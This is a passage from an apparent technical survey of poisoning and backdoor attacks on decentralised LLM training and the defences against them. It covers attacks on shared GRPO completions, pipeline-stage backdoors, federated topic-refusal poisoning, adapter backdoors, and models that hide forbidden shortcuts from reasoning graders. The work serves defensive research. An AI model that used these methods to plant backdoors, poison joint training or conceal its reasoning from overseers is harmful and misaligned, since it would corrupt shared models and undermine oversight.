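The judge in these experiments reads the model's reasoning, and its verdict changes the reward, so training favours reasoning that the judge approves of as well as correct answers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI instead keeps graders from seeing the reasoning.

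A model can learn to satisfy the grader without changing its behaviour. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut and describes it in its reasoning. If the grader penalises that reasoning, the model gets more reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and the developer loses the evidence. Reasoning that no grader has scored is more likely to show what the model is doing.

The two approaches address different dangers. A developer that generates all the completions on its own machines has no outsiders inserting text into the reasoning. In a decentralised network, attackers put the phrase and the false equation in the reasoning, so a judge that read only the final answer would miss both. A network could reduce the conflict by using the judge only to discard completions from other nodes, so that it never affected the rewards for a node's own completions. The node's model would still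 learn from outside text that the judge had selected, and the judge could no longer help honest models unlearn poison they had already picked up.

### Harmless-looking text that carries a trait

A judge that screens completions may miss traits passed on through subliminal learning, because the completions may contain no detectable sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for an animal, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists acquired the preference, even after the researchers had filtered the lists. The effect depended on both models having the same origin, because their weights then respond to training in similar ways.

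A dishonest node could try the same thing in decentralised GRPO by fine-tuning a copy of the shared model to have a harmful trait, using it to solve mathematics problems and submitting the correct solutions. A judge would find nothing wrong with them. The top-50 check would probably accept most of them, because a slightly altered model tends to choose tokens that are also likely under the original. TOPLOC would pass any of them, since the node could calculate the fingerprint with the shared model.

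Recomputation with an assigned seed would be much harder to defeat. The altered model would sometimes choose a token that the original model would not have chosen with that seed, and the verifier would detect this unless the two candidates were almost tied. This defence checks which model wrote the text, so it doesn't require the trait to be visible in the text.

Nodes in a heterogeneous network can't recompute each other's completions, but models of different origin should also be less susceptible to this kind of trait transfer. The most exposed network may be one where participants start from the same public model and then train their copies separately, such as a swarm in which many people start from the same small Qwen model. The copies might still be similar enough to pass on a trait, but too different for one node to reproduce another's text.

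The transfer might not work through GRPO. Cloud and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the second model learns to imitate every example. Under GRPO, a model learns to imitate only completions with a positive advantage, and it learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right. An attacker in vertical training could give the altered model's correct solutions a positive advantage by grouping them with random wrong answers, as in the equation attack. The honest nodes' completions would also contribute to training, and might dilute a weak signal more than they would dilute an explicit phrase.

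### Rewards for individual tokens

All the attacks depend on GRPO giving the same advantage to every token, so the most direct remedy would be to score tokens separately. A judge could mark the inserted phrase and leave the rest of the solution alone. GRPO would then use

$$A_{i,t} = m_{i,t}\,A_i$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. The model would still learn from the correct solution, which the all-or-nothing judge throws away. With a negative advantage for the marked tokens, training would also discourage the phrase.

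Blagoev and colleagues call this the ideal defence but consider it impractical, because it needs a model that already performs the task well enough to judge each token. They list it as future work in their post for Gensyn. The dense rewards in the previous section wouldn't be enough, because the score would have to measure whether each token belongs in the solution, not whether it makes success more likely.

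Scoring each sentence separately might be a workable compromise. The judge already has instructions to examine each sentence, so it could reject individual sentences instead of the entire completion. If it wrongly rejected a sentence, the model would lose only part of a good solution. But the false equation would be harder to remove cleanly, because later steps may depend on it.

A node could also filter what it learns without a judge, by ignoring tokens to which its own model assigns extremely low probability. This would remove the first words of an unfamiliar phrase and, with a strict enough threshold, the false 5. Unlike the top-50 check, it wouldn't require other nodes to have the same weights, because it doesn't test whether the sender was honest. But it would also remove the most surprising parts of good solutions, which are what a weak model can learn from a stronger one and a main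 reason for nodes with different models to share completions.

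## Nodes that send activations or weight updates

A node that shares completions can influence other models only through the text they train on. In some decentralised systems, nodes instead exchange activations or weight updates. A dishonest node in such a system can build a harmful behaviour on its own machine and insert it directly into the joint model, without needing a reward that favours it.

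### Sharing a whole model or dividing it into stages

In data parallelism, every node holds the whole model and trains it on different data. The nodes then combine their work, usually by averaging gradients or changes to the weights. Federated learning is a version in which participants keep their data private and a server averages their updates. To save bandwidth, participants often leave the base model unchanged and share only the weights that LoRA adds, called an adapter.

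Pipeline parallelism suits models too large for one machine. Each node holds a stage, which is a group of consecutive layers. The first stage converts the text into activations, a list of numbers for each token. Each middle stage transforms the activations it receives and passes the result on, so its node never receives the text. The last stage calculates the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each node uses them to update its own layers.

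Like gradients, activations take up much more space than text. In a small model with 1,024 activations per token, a text of 1,024 tokens produces about a million numbers at each boundary between stages, or 2 megabytes in a 16-bit format, while the text itself takes up about 4 kilobytes. Large systems often combine the two arrangements, with several nodes holding copies of each stage and averaging their weight gradients.

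### A backdoor from the middle of a pipeline

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and four colleagues study an adversary who controls one middle stage of the pipeline and has no access to the training data. Their attack leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged. An earlier attack on pipelines flipped the signs of activations and sent noise backwards, which a developer would notice in the loss.

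Before the joint training starts, the adversary takes the public base model and trains only the layers she expects to hold, so that the model answers harmful requests containing a trigger and refuses the others. She then subtracts the original weights from the trained ones to get the change that produces the backdoor. During the joint training, she adds this change to her layers in small portions while they also learn the real task.

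The researchers divided Llama-3.2 1B into four stages of four layers and gave the adversary control of the second. The joint task was supervised fine-tuning on conversations about finance. Afterwards, the model gave unsafe answers to 94% of held-out harmful requests that contained the trigger, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. A model fine-tuned without an attack did so about 20% of the time.

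After they trained the model on refusals, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the requests. When the adversary instead added the whole change at the start, the same safety training erased it. One possible reason is that the finance training had less time to wear away the portions added later.

The survival rate is surprising because Sanderson and colleagues completely removed a similar backdoor with clean preference training. Both groups trained against the behaviour that the trigger was meant to produce, so the difference isn't explained by one group training against the wrong behaviour. The training methods and models differed, and more safety training might have removed more of the backdoor. The adversary's preparation, the safety training and the test all used the same collection of harmful requests, so the 94% may overstate how well the backdoor works on other kinds of request.

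The adversary must know the base model and which layers she will hold. The base model is hard to hide in an open network, and if she doesn't know her layers in advance, she can prepare a change for every possible stage.

The researchers tested no defence, and only one node held each stage in their experiment, so the adversary's copy could not be compared with another. If several nodes held the same stage and applied the same averaged gradients, their weights should stay nearly identical, and comparing them would reveal an altered copy. With only one copy, an auditor who had the stage's inputs and gradients could repeat a training step and see that it did not produce the new weights. Verde, the dispute system described earlier, is designed for this kind of check.

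### What SENTINEL can detect

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted machines between the stages to check every activation and gradient that passes. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the signals from a stage:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

Here $\bar h_t$ is the current average over all copies of the stage. For activations, $\beta$ is 0.9, so the latest batch contributes a tenth of the new average. The verifier measures how far each node's signal is from the previous average in four ways, such as the share of numbers with the opposite sign. If any distance is far outside its usual range, the node receives a violation. Five violations or a single extreme one lead to a ban, but a long run of normal signals cancels a violation.

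Dolatabadi and colleagues tested seven kinds of sabotage. The dishonest nodes sent constants, random values, rescaled values, values with flipped signs, values with added noise, outdated values, or noise designed to look statistically normal. All of these are meant to disrupt training, and the study explicitly excludes backdoors.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of banned nodes that were malicious with the share of malicious nodes that the system banned. A score of 100% means that the system banned every malicious node and no honest ones.

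| Model and attack | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 12 activation attacks tested separately | 88–100% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, 12 gradient attacks tested separately | 0% for four, 86–100% for eight |
| 0.6 billion parameters, mixed attacks on three datasets | 87–90% |
| 4 billion parameters, mixed activation attacks | 80% |

*SENTINEL* reports scores below 85% for some attacks, although its introduction claims scores consistently above 90% and its conclusion claims 85%. The four missed gradient attacks did limited damage, raising the final validation loss from about 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. Without verification, the worst activation attack raised it to 11.76.

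Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that undetected nodes can move training only a limited distance from a solution, in proportion to the detection threshold. This is reassuring about sabotage, but a model can satisfy this kind of guarantee and still contain a backdoor. A solution here is a point where the training loss has levelled off, and the backdoored pipeline model had an almost normal loss. The trigger also need not appear in anyone's training data. If it doesn't, the backdoored layers process only ordinary text, and their activations may look ordinary too.

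The method needs an honest majority among the copies of each stage. If an organiser assigns nodes to stages at random, the proof guarantees this with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ when the number of malicious nodes $b$ satisfies

$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

where $p$ is the number of stages and $d$ the number of copies of each. The main experiments used 16 stages and eight copies. For 95% certainty, the right-hand side is then negative, so the formula guarantees nothing at that size. With 100 copies of each stage, it would allow about 528 malicious nodes out of 1,600, or 33%. The experiments avoided this problem by fixing the number of malicious nodes at each stage.

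SENTINEL also assumes that the first and last stages are honest and that only honest nodes take part in the first 1,000 steps. The models in these tests were trained from scratch on web text for 5,000 steps, but a post-training run may be shorter than the 1,000-step warm-up.

An older alternative is to have a second node repeat each node's work. This detected every attack in the comparison but halved the training speed. It might also detect the pipeline backdoor, because an honest duplicate's activations would soon differ from those of the altered layers.

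### Making a shared model refuse a topic

In federated learning, a dishonest participant sends changes to the whole model or to a shared adapter. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, did this to make a joint model refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic. The attack needs no trigger, so it affects anyone who asks about the topic. In a related test without federated learning, they built a medical chatbot on an adapter trained on data that was 1% poisoned, and it refused 23% of questions from patients listed as South Asian.

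In the federated experiments, ten participants fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 30 rounds. Each honest participant had 500 examples of ordinary instructions and safety refusals. A malicious participant trained on refusals to answer questions about the topic and on helpful answers to similar questions about other groups, so that the model would learn to refuse only questions about the topic. In a stronger version of the attack, the malicious participant also changed its loss function to give refusals more weight.

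With one malicious participant out of ten, the joint model refused 59% of questions on the chosen topic when the attacker changed only the data, and 66% when it also changed the loss. These are averages over four topics: men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. The model refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics.

Al Mamun and colleagues then made two out of ten participants malicious and tested four defences at the server. The table gives refusal rates for questions about the Democratic Party.

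| Defence | Poisoned data | Poisoned data and altered loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% |
| m-Krum | 92% | 96% |
| FreqFed | 94% | 97% |
| Mesas | 93% | 96% |
| AlignIns | 91% | 94% |

All four compare the participants' updates with one another or with an earlier update and try to exclude or outweigh the suspicious ones. Al Mamun and colleagues report that these defences stop attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. Refusal is harder to detect because the model already knows how to refuse. To raise the probability of a refusal from $p$ to $\alpha$, the model's output distribution must change by at least

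$$D(\alpha\,\|\,p) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

Going from 1% to 90% gives a KL divergence of about 3.8. For a kind of answer that the model gives once in a million times, reaching 90% would take at least 12.1. The formula doesn't prove that the attack will escape detection, because it measures changes in the model's answers, while the server compares changes in weights. When the weights were measured, though, the poisoned updates were closer to the previous joint model than the honest ones were, so a server looking for outliers was unlikely to reject them.

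The honest participants trained on general instructions, few of which are likely to concern the chosen topic. Their data did little to counteract the attack, as was true of the honest votes in the experiments with feedback buttons. A developer could find the refusals by asking the finished model about many subjects, but only if the chosen topic was among them.

### Testing a neighbour's adapter before merging it

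Some networks have no server, and each node averages its adapter with those of its neighbours. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 nodes with three neighbours each. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger. This adapter made up a quarter of each neighbour's average, and the neighbours then passed on part of the backdoor.

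In tests with two models and two datasets, the attacker's neighbours ended up refusing 48% to 63% of triggered requests on average. In one setting, the refusal rate stayed close to normal for the first 12 of 24 rounds and then climbed quickly, so testing only the early models would have missed the backdoor.

The CHORUS defence examines how a received adapter behaves instead of how far its weights are from those of other adapters. In the first test, the receiver puts an example of a refusal into a prompt and counts how often the adapter copies it. Backdoored adapters copied it more often, even when the example used a different trigger word. All the nodes that received the adapter share their results and decide by majority vote whether to reject it.

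The second test looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorised. The receivers collect sentences that the adapter keeps producing, and each measures how much more likely a sentence $y$ becomes when it appears as an example in the prompt:

$$\Delta(y) = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid \text{with example}) - \ell(y \mid \text{without example})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability per token. An adapter that has memorised the sentence already gives it a high probability, so the example changes that probability little. For one sentence, $\Delta$ was about 1.07 for honest receivers and −0.08 for the attacker. A node rejects an adapter whose $\Delta$ is less than a tenth of the node's own.

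Each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters in the main setting, but together the tests caught them all. The average refusal rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%, about the same as if the attacker's identity had been known. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. AlignIns, adapted to this network, rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. The extra computation in CHORUS made training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

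Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the trigger words in the first test and trained against them. By round 15, the attacker's adapter would have passed that test, but the second test still caught it. They did not try an attacker who trained against the second test. The second test's threshold of 0.1 also leaves little room for error. The lowest ratio for an honest adapter was 0.110, and they chose the threshold using ratios from these same experiments.

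The defence covers only backdoors that cause refusals, so it may miss one that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It might also miss the topic attack by Al Mamun and colleagues, because they trained their models on many differently worded refusals, which left no single sentence to memorise. The defence also needs an honest majority among each node's neighbours, so an attacker who controlled two of a node's three neighbours could outvote the third.

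### What each channel lets a defender check

| | Text | Activations and gradients | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary can change | Completions, and sometimes prompts | The weights of its own layers and the signals they send | Any of the shared weights |
| What limits the effect | Honest nodes' rewards and loss | The rest of the model, and honest copies of the stage | Averaging with honest updates |
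| What a defender can inspect | The meaning of the text, its answer and its probability under a known model | Statistics of the signals, or a repeat of the stage's calculations | The weights, and the behaviour of the model they produce |

An adversary that sends text has the least direct control, and a person or a judge model can read the text before anyone trains on it. With weight updates, the adversary can install a behaviour that no honest node has rewarded. But the defender can load the update into a model and query it, so CHORUS can work without comparing an adapter to a large group.

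Activations are the hardest to interpret, because a defender in the middle of a pipeline receives neither readable text nor a complete model to test. The most reliable check is to repeat the sender's calculations, which requires a trusted copy of its layers. This check is difficult in federated learning because a server cannot repeat training on data that participants keep private. A dishonest participant could also invent data that produces the update it wants to send.

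### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

All three attacks in this section used supervised fine-tuning, and SENTINEL's tests used training from scratch. None of these results has yet been shown for reinforcement learning. The pipeline researchers write that their attack would apply there, which is plausible because the adversary edits her layers directly and doesn't depend on the loss. Rewards would discourage the backdoor only if its trigger appeared in the training prompts.

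Pipelines spread over the internet are less practical for reinforcement learning, because each new token of a completion has to pass through every stage before the model can start on the next. With four stages and a delay of 50 milliseconds per message, network delays would add 200 seconds to a completion of 1,000 tokens. A system can generate many completions at once to use that time, but nodes that each hold a full model avoid the delay.

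Reinforcement learning might also make a planted change easier to detect. Miahi and Belilovsky found that few of a model's rounded weights normally change in one step. An adversary who added a ready-made backdoor might change many more, unless she spread the change over many steps. A defender could check shared weight updates for an unusual number of changed weights, but in a pipeline the altered weights stay on the adversary's machine until she hands over her part of the finished model.

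## How these threat models differ from classic adversarial robustness

Researchers studied attacks on machine learning long before language models had a post-training stage. They defined the attacks precisely and proved that some defences work, but each proof depends on assumptions that often don't hold in post-training.

### Small changes to an input

The best-known attacks target a finished classifier. An attacker alters an image so slightly that a person would not notice, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

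$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $L$ the loss of a model with weights $\theta$. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change. Under a common limit, the attacker can change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

Changes this small can still add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by 0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. Moving every pixel by 8/255 (about 0.031) in the harmful direction shifts the sum by 0.31, which may be enough to change the answer. In a neural network, the attacker finds the harmful direction from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step, brings the image back within the limit if necessary, and repeats.

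The standard defence, adversarial training, runs this attack on the training images and trains the model to label the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits was over 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and their model for small colour photographs was 46% accurate. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. It reached similar losses every time, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

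This defence needs a limit $\varepsilon$ within which the correct answer stays the same. Such a limit is reasonable for images, but text has no agreed measure of distance. Changing "2 + 2 = 4" to "2 + 2 = 5" alters one token and makes the statement false, while a paraphrase can alter every token and keep the meaning. A dishonest node that writes a completion from scratch also has no original text to stay close to.

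Research on classic adversarial robustness tests a defence against the worst attack the threat model allows, including attacks by someone who knows how the defence works. This practice also applies to post-training poisoning, but only a few of the defences in earlier sections, such as the bait answers and CHORUS, have been tested this way.

### Corrupting a fixed dataset

In classic data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to a training set and the developer then trains on all of it. If $D$ contains $n$ clean examples and $D_p$ is the poison, the attacker solves

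$$\max_{|D_p|\le\varepsilon n} L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\,D\cup D_p)$$

In an early example from 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Blagoev and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the model's overall performance.

For this aim, the natural measure of the attacker's budget is the share of the data that is poisoned. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$. The loss on clean data is $\theta^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta=0$, and the loss on poisoned data is $(\theta-b)^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta=b$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned, training settles at $\theta=\varepsilon b$, and the loss on clean data rises by $\varepsilon^2b^2/2$. Doubling the poisoned share therefore quadruples the rise in clean loss, regardless of the size of the dataset.

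Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove the same quadratic rule for any sufficiently smooth loss if the clean data determine every parameter. When they trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage followed a different power of $\varepsilon$, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data cause the difference.

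Developers can filter out unusual examples before training, or use a training method with a certified bound, a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change an answer. One such method splits the data into 101 parts, trains a separate classifier on each and lets them vote. Each poisoned example lands in one part, so it can change at most one vote. If an answer wins by 70 votes to 31, overturning it would take at least 20 poisoned examples.

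Filtering works only if clean examples resemble one another more than they resemble the poison. The voting proof assumes a small set of possible answers and a dataset that stays fixed during training. Demonstrations, preference labels and prompts are fixed datasets, so some of these methods carry over, although the filters that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried on preference pairs mostly failed. Voting might suit reward models, since a comparison between two answers has only two outcomes. A developer could train several reward models on labels from different annotators, so that a single corrupt annotator would control only one vote.

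In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on the current model. Once honest nodes pass on an attacker's phrase, the poisoned share of the data can exceed the attacker's share. Splitting the nodes into isolated groups would restore the proof, but it would also end the exchange between nodes that is the network's purpose.

### Krum, step by step

When many machines train one model together, a server usually averages their gradients. An attacker who controls one of the $n$ machines can then set the average to any vector $U$ by sending $nU-H$, where $H$ is the sum of the other machines' gradients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that every weighted sum with fixed, nonzero weights has this weakness. "Byzantine" is the usual term for a machine that may send anything.

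Their alternative, Krum, picks one gradient that has close neighbours. The server must assume a maximum number $f$ of dishonest machines, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the squared distance between every pair of gradients.
2. Give each gradient a score, the sum of its $n-f-2$ smallest squared distances to the others.
3. Update the model with the lowest-scoring gradient and ignore the rest.

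Suppose five machines send two-dimensional gradients and at most one machine is dishonest. Each score then uses $5-1-2=2$ distances.

| Machine | Gradient | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| B | (4, 4) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| C | (4, 5) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| D | (5, 3) | 2 and 5 | 7 |
| E (dishonest) | (−36, −36) | 3,121 and 3,200 | 6,321 |

The average of all five gradients is (−4, −4), the opposite of the honest average of (4, 4). Krum picks B's gradient, which happens to equal the honest average.

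When Krum adds up a gradient's distances to the others, it leaves out the most distant ones. If it included them all, two dishonest machines could collude, with one sending a huge gradient that moves the centre and the other sending a gradient at the new centre.

The proof assumes that there are enough honest machines ($2f+2<n$), that the honest gradients are independent samples from one distribution, and that they agree fairly well. With five machines and $f=1$, the true gradient must be more than about 4.24 times as long as the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. If we take the honest average in the table as the true gradient, its length is about 5.7 and the typical distance is 1, so the condition holds.

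Krum can fail when honest gradients disagree more. Suppose they are (4, 1), (−2, 1), (1, 4) and (1, −2), with an average of (1, 1), and the dishonest machine sends (−0.5, −0.5). Its score of 9 is lower than the honest scores, which are 22.5 or 36, so Krum picks the dishonest gradient and the model moves in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that such attacks can work in larger systems too. The attackers there know the honest gradients and all send the same small negative multiple of the honest average.

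Later variants tolerate more dishonest machines but still depend on agreement among the honest ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Krum to work whenever fewer than half the machines are dishonest. For a similar variant, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves an error bound with the factor

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

The squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. When one machine in five is dishonest, $\kappa$ is 8. If the honest gradients spread out twice as far, this bound quadruples.

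Krum applies most directly to systems where nodes exchange gradients or weight updates. Even there it can fail if the poisoned updates are not outliers, as m-Krum did against the attack that made a shared model refuse questions about one topic.

Defences like Krum are less suited to completions, because honest completions are meant to differ. A node could calculate the gradient from each sender's completions and run Krum on those gradients, which Blagoev and colleagues did not try. This might not help much, since gradients in reinforcement learning are noisy and a poisoned solution is mostly ordinary mathematics. In vertical training, the nodes also answer different prompts, and *PIRATE* (2019) noted that most defences of this type work poorly when machines hold different kinds of data.

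### How far the comparison with federated learning goes

In a short appendix, Blagoev and colleagues compare their setting with federated learning, using the example of a federated classifier and vertical training in which all nodes hold the same model. The reward function corresponds to the classifier's loss, and a node's prompts and reference answers correspond to a participant's private examples and labels.

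Vertical training gives an attacker more freedom because choosing prompts in decentralised GRPO is like choosing one's own training data in federated learning. But a classifier's whole output is a single label, and the loss depends on that label, so an attacker needs wrongly labelled examples to teach a federated classifier a mistake. In decentralised GRPO, an attacker can submit correct answers because the poison is in the reasoning.

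A participant in federated learning sends a finished update, whereas a node that receives a completion calculates the update itself, so the sender cannot make it apply an arbitrary update.

In federated learning, simple averaging limits an honestly scaled update to its share of the total, but a vertical attacker can give a poisoned completion more weight by choosing the other completions in its group.

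### Changing an agent's rewards

In classic reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. A reward-poisoning attacker changes the reward on its way to the agent, hoping that the agent will adopt a target policy (a rule for choosing actions). If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the false one, an attack over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps costs

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|r_{h,t}-\hat r_{h,t}\right|$$

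The usual defences detect tampering or train the agent to tolerate a limited amount of it. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which environments an attacker can poison with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than $T$. This is possible in principle because a good learner tries inferior actions less and less often. The attacker leaves the rewards for the target actions alone and makes the alternatives look worse, so it tampers only when the agent tries one of them.

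Their result covers linear Markov decision processes (linear MDPs), environments in which rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear functions of known features. The attacker looks for false reward parameters that meet three conditions:

- The rewards for the target actions stay the same.
- The parameters stay within a size limit.
- In every state the target policy reaches, the target action beats each alternative by at least a margin $\epsilon$.

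A cheap attack exists if and only if the largest achievable margin, $\epsilon^*$, is positive.

Suppose there is one state, in which the target action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other action gives 0.8. If the two actions have separate features, the attacker can report 0.3 whenever the agent takes the other action, so that the target action looks better by a margin of 0.2. If the agent tries the other action 100 times in 10,000 episodes, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of 50.

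Now suppose that both actions share a single feature, with a value of 0.5 for the target and 0.8 for the other action, and that the reward is this feature times a parameter whose true value is 1. If the target's reward stays at 0.5, the parameter must stay at 1, so the other action's reward must stay at 0.8. The margin is −0.3, and no attack can succeed with only a little tampering, even if the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defence. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that their test also predicted how hard more complex environments were to poison once they had approximated them as linear, though the proof does not cover the original environments.

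The theory is most relevant to the attacks on the training platform and reward service described earlier, in which an attacker changes labels or scores. A trigger may act like a separate feature because honest prompts don't contain it, so an attacker could change the scores of triggered answers without affecting others. This is only an analogy, since a language model learns its own features during training.

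The cost formula does not capture post-training attacks that leave every reward correct. Poisoned prompts in RLVR and poisoned completions in decentralised GRPO both do this, so $C$ is zero even though the attacks succeed. A classic attacker changes rewards because the target policy would otherwise earn less than the best one. A model that writes the attacker's phrase and then the right answer already earns as much as a clean model, so the attacker does not need to change the rewards.

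The classic learner also trains only on actions it took itself, whereas a dishonest node in decentralised GRPO can supply the actions as well.

An attack can do harm without lowering the reward, but some attacks do lower it. In the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, honest models' rewards fell significantly during the code-library attack and slightly during the phrase attack. Models that had learned the false equation also solved far fewer held-out problems involving 2 and 2. A developer could notice such a drop only by comparing against a clean run or by using a test that happened to cover the affected problems.

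### Norms, shares, counts and nodes

The limits on the attacker in these settings are in units that do not convert easily. A norm limits how much the attacker may change each input, but not how many inputs the attacker may change.

Whether share or count matters more depends on what the clean data teach about the attacker's chosen behaviour. In the one-parameter model above, clean examples pull $\theta$ back towards 0, so the share decides the outcome. Add a second parameter $\phi$ that affects only the response to a trigger. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they exert no pull on $\phi$. If $\phi$ starts at 0 and the poison favours $b$, then after $T$ small training steps with learning rate $\eta$,

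$$\phi \approx b\left(1-e^{-\eta\varepsilon T}\right)$$

At a fixed batch size, $\varepsilon T$ is proportional to the number of poisoned examples the model has trained on. Adding clean data lowers $\varepsilon$ but raises $T$ by the same factor, so the poison works just as well. The quadratic rule of Halder and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the clean data don't determine $\phi$.

Real networks are far more complicated, but experiments on backdoors fit this picture. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made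 up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. But they always matched the number of refusals in the data to the number of poisoned examples, so none of the added examples involved harmful requests. The result does not show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

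The number of poisoned examples required varies with the behaviour and the training stage. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result is for making models produce gibberish, in models much smaller than the leading ones, and doesn't show that so few documents could teach a model to steal data.

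*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a more demanding backdoor, which has to run an attacker's command and survive clean post-training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or about 100 million tokens, the more effective trigger made the 4-billion-parameter model run the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. The success rate was still above zero at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 gibberish documents. Every model in the study trained on 100 billion tokens, so the results cannot separate the effect of the poisoned share from the effect of the number of poisoned tokens.

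Counts of poisoned data can be misleading in reinforcement learning because one poisoned prompt produces many completions. In the RLVR experiments, the model answered each of the 200 poisoned tasks eight times in each of five passes, producing 8,000 completions.

The poisoned share of the training data still matters where honest data contradict the poison, as when false labels are scattered over ordinary preference pairs. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), research has concentrated on shares of 5% or less because an outside attacker must avoid alerting the developer. But a malicious developer or training platform could poison all the data.

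An attacker's budget counted in nodes is not always equivalent to a share of the network either. Blagoev and colleagues treat one dishonest node in four as equivalent to two in eight, but Krum's original proof requires $2f+2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of dishonest nodes and $n$ is the total. Two in eight meets this condition, but one in four does not because $2f+2$ equals $n$. In an open network, the organiser may not know $f$, since one person can register many nodes.

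### Are these problems becoming too vague to study?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. An attack on an image classifier aims to produce a wrong label, must keep the change to the image within a set norm, and can be found efficiently using gradients. With language models, "harmful" text has no formal definition, attackers may use any text they like, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Even the norm-limited image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, so they see little hope of solving less clearly defined problems.

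They describe three problems with studying poisoning. The behaviours that attackers want are poorly defined, and developers already train against many of them. Poison can enter at several training stages, and a later stage can overwrite an earlier one. Training a leading model can also cost millions of dollars, so researchers can't afford to train clean and poisoned versions to compare. The RLVR experiments illustrate the first problem, because automatic judges disagreed about how many of a poisoned model's answers were successful attacks.

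Rando and colleagues also answer the objection that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy examples to real security. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even when nobody can define the harm precisely, but they want papers that aim at scientific understanding to choose narrow, formal problems. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that most models still produce harmful text under the worst attacks.

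A third objection is that companies can surround a model with filters and other safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that these protect users, but warn that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

The argument in *Position* seems weaker for some kinds of poisoning than for jailbreaks. In the attacks on shared completions, a program can check whether a phrase or a false sum appears, the attacker's share is known, and the models are small enough to train many times. The pretraining study trained 72 models, and Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both that study and *Position*. The study's team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. This is the kind of narrow problem that *Position* recommends, but it leaves open whether the result holds for the behaviours people worry about most.

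The table sets the four older settings against post-training.

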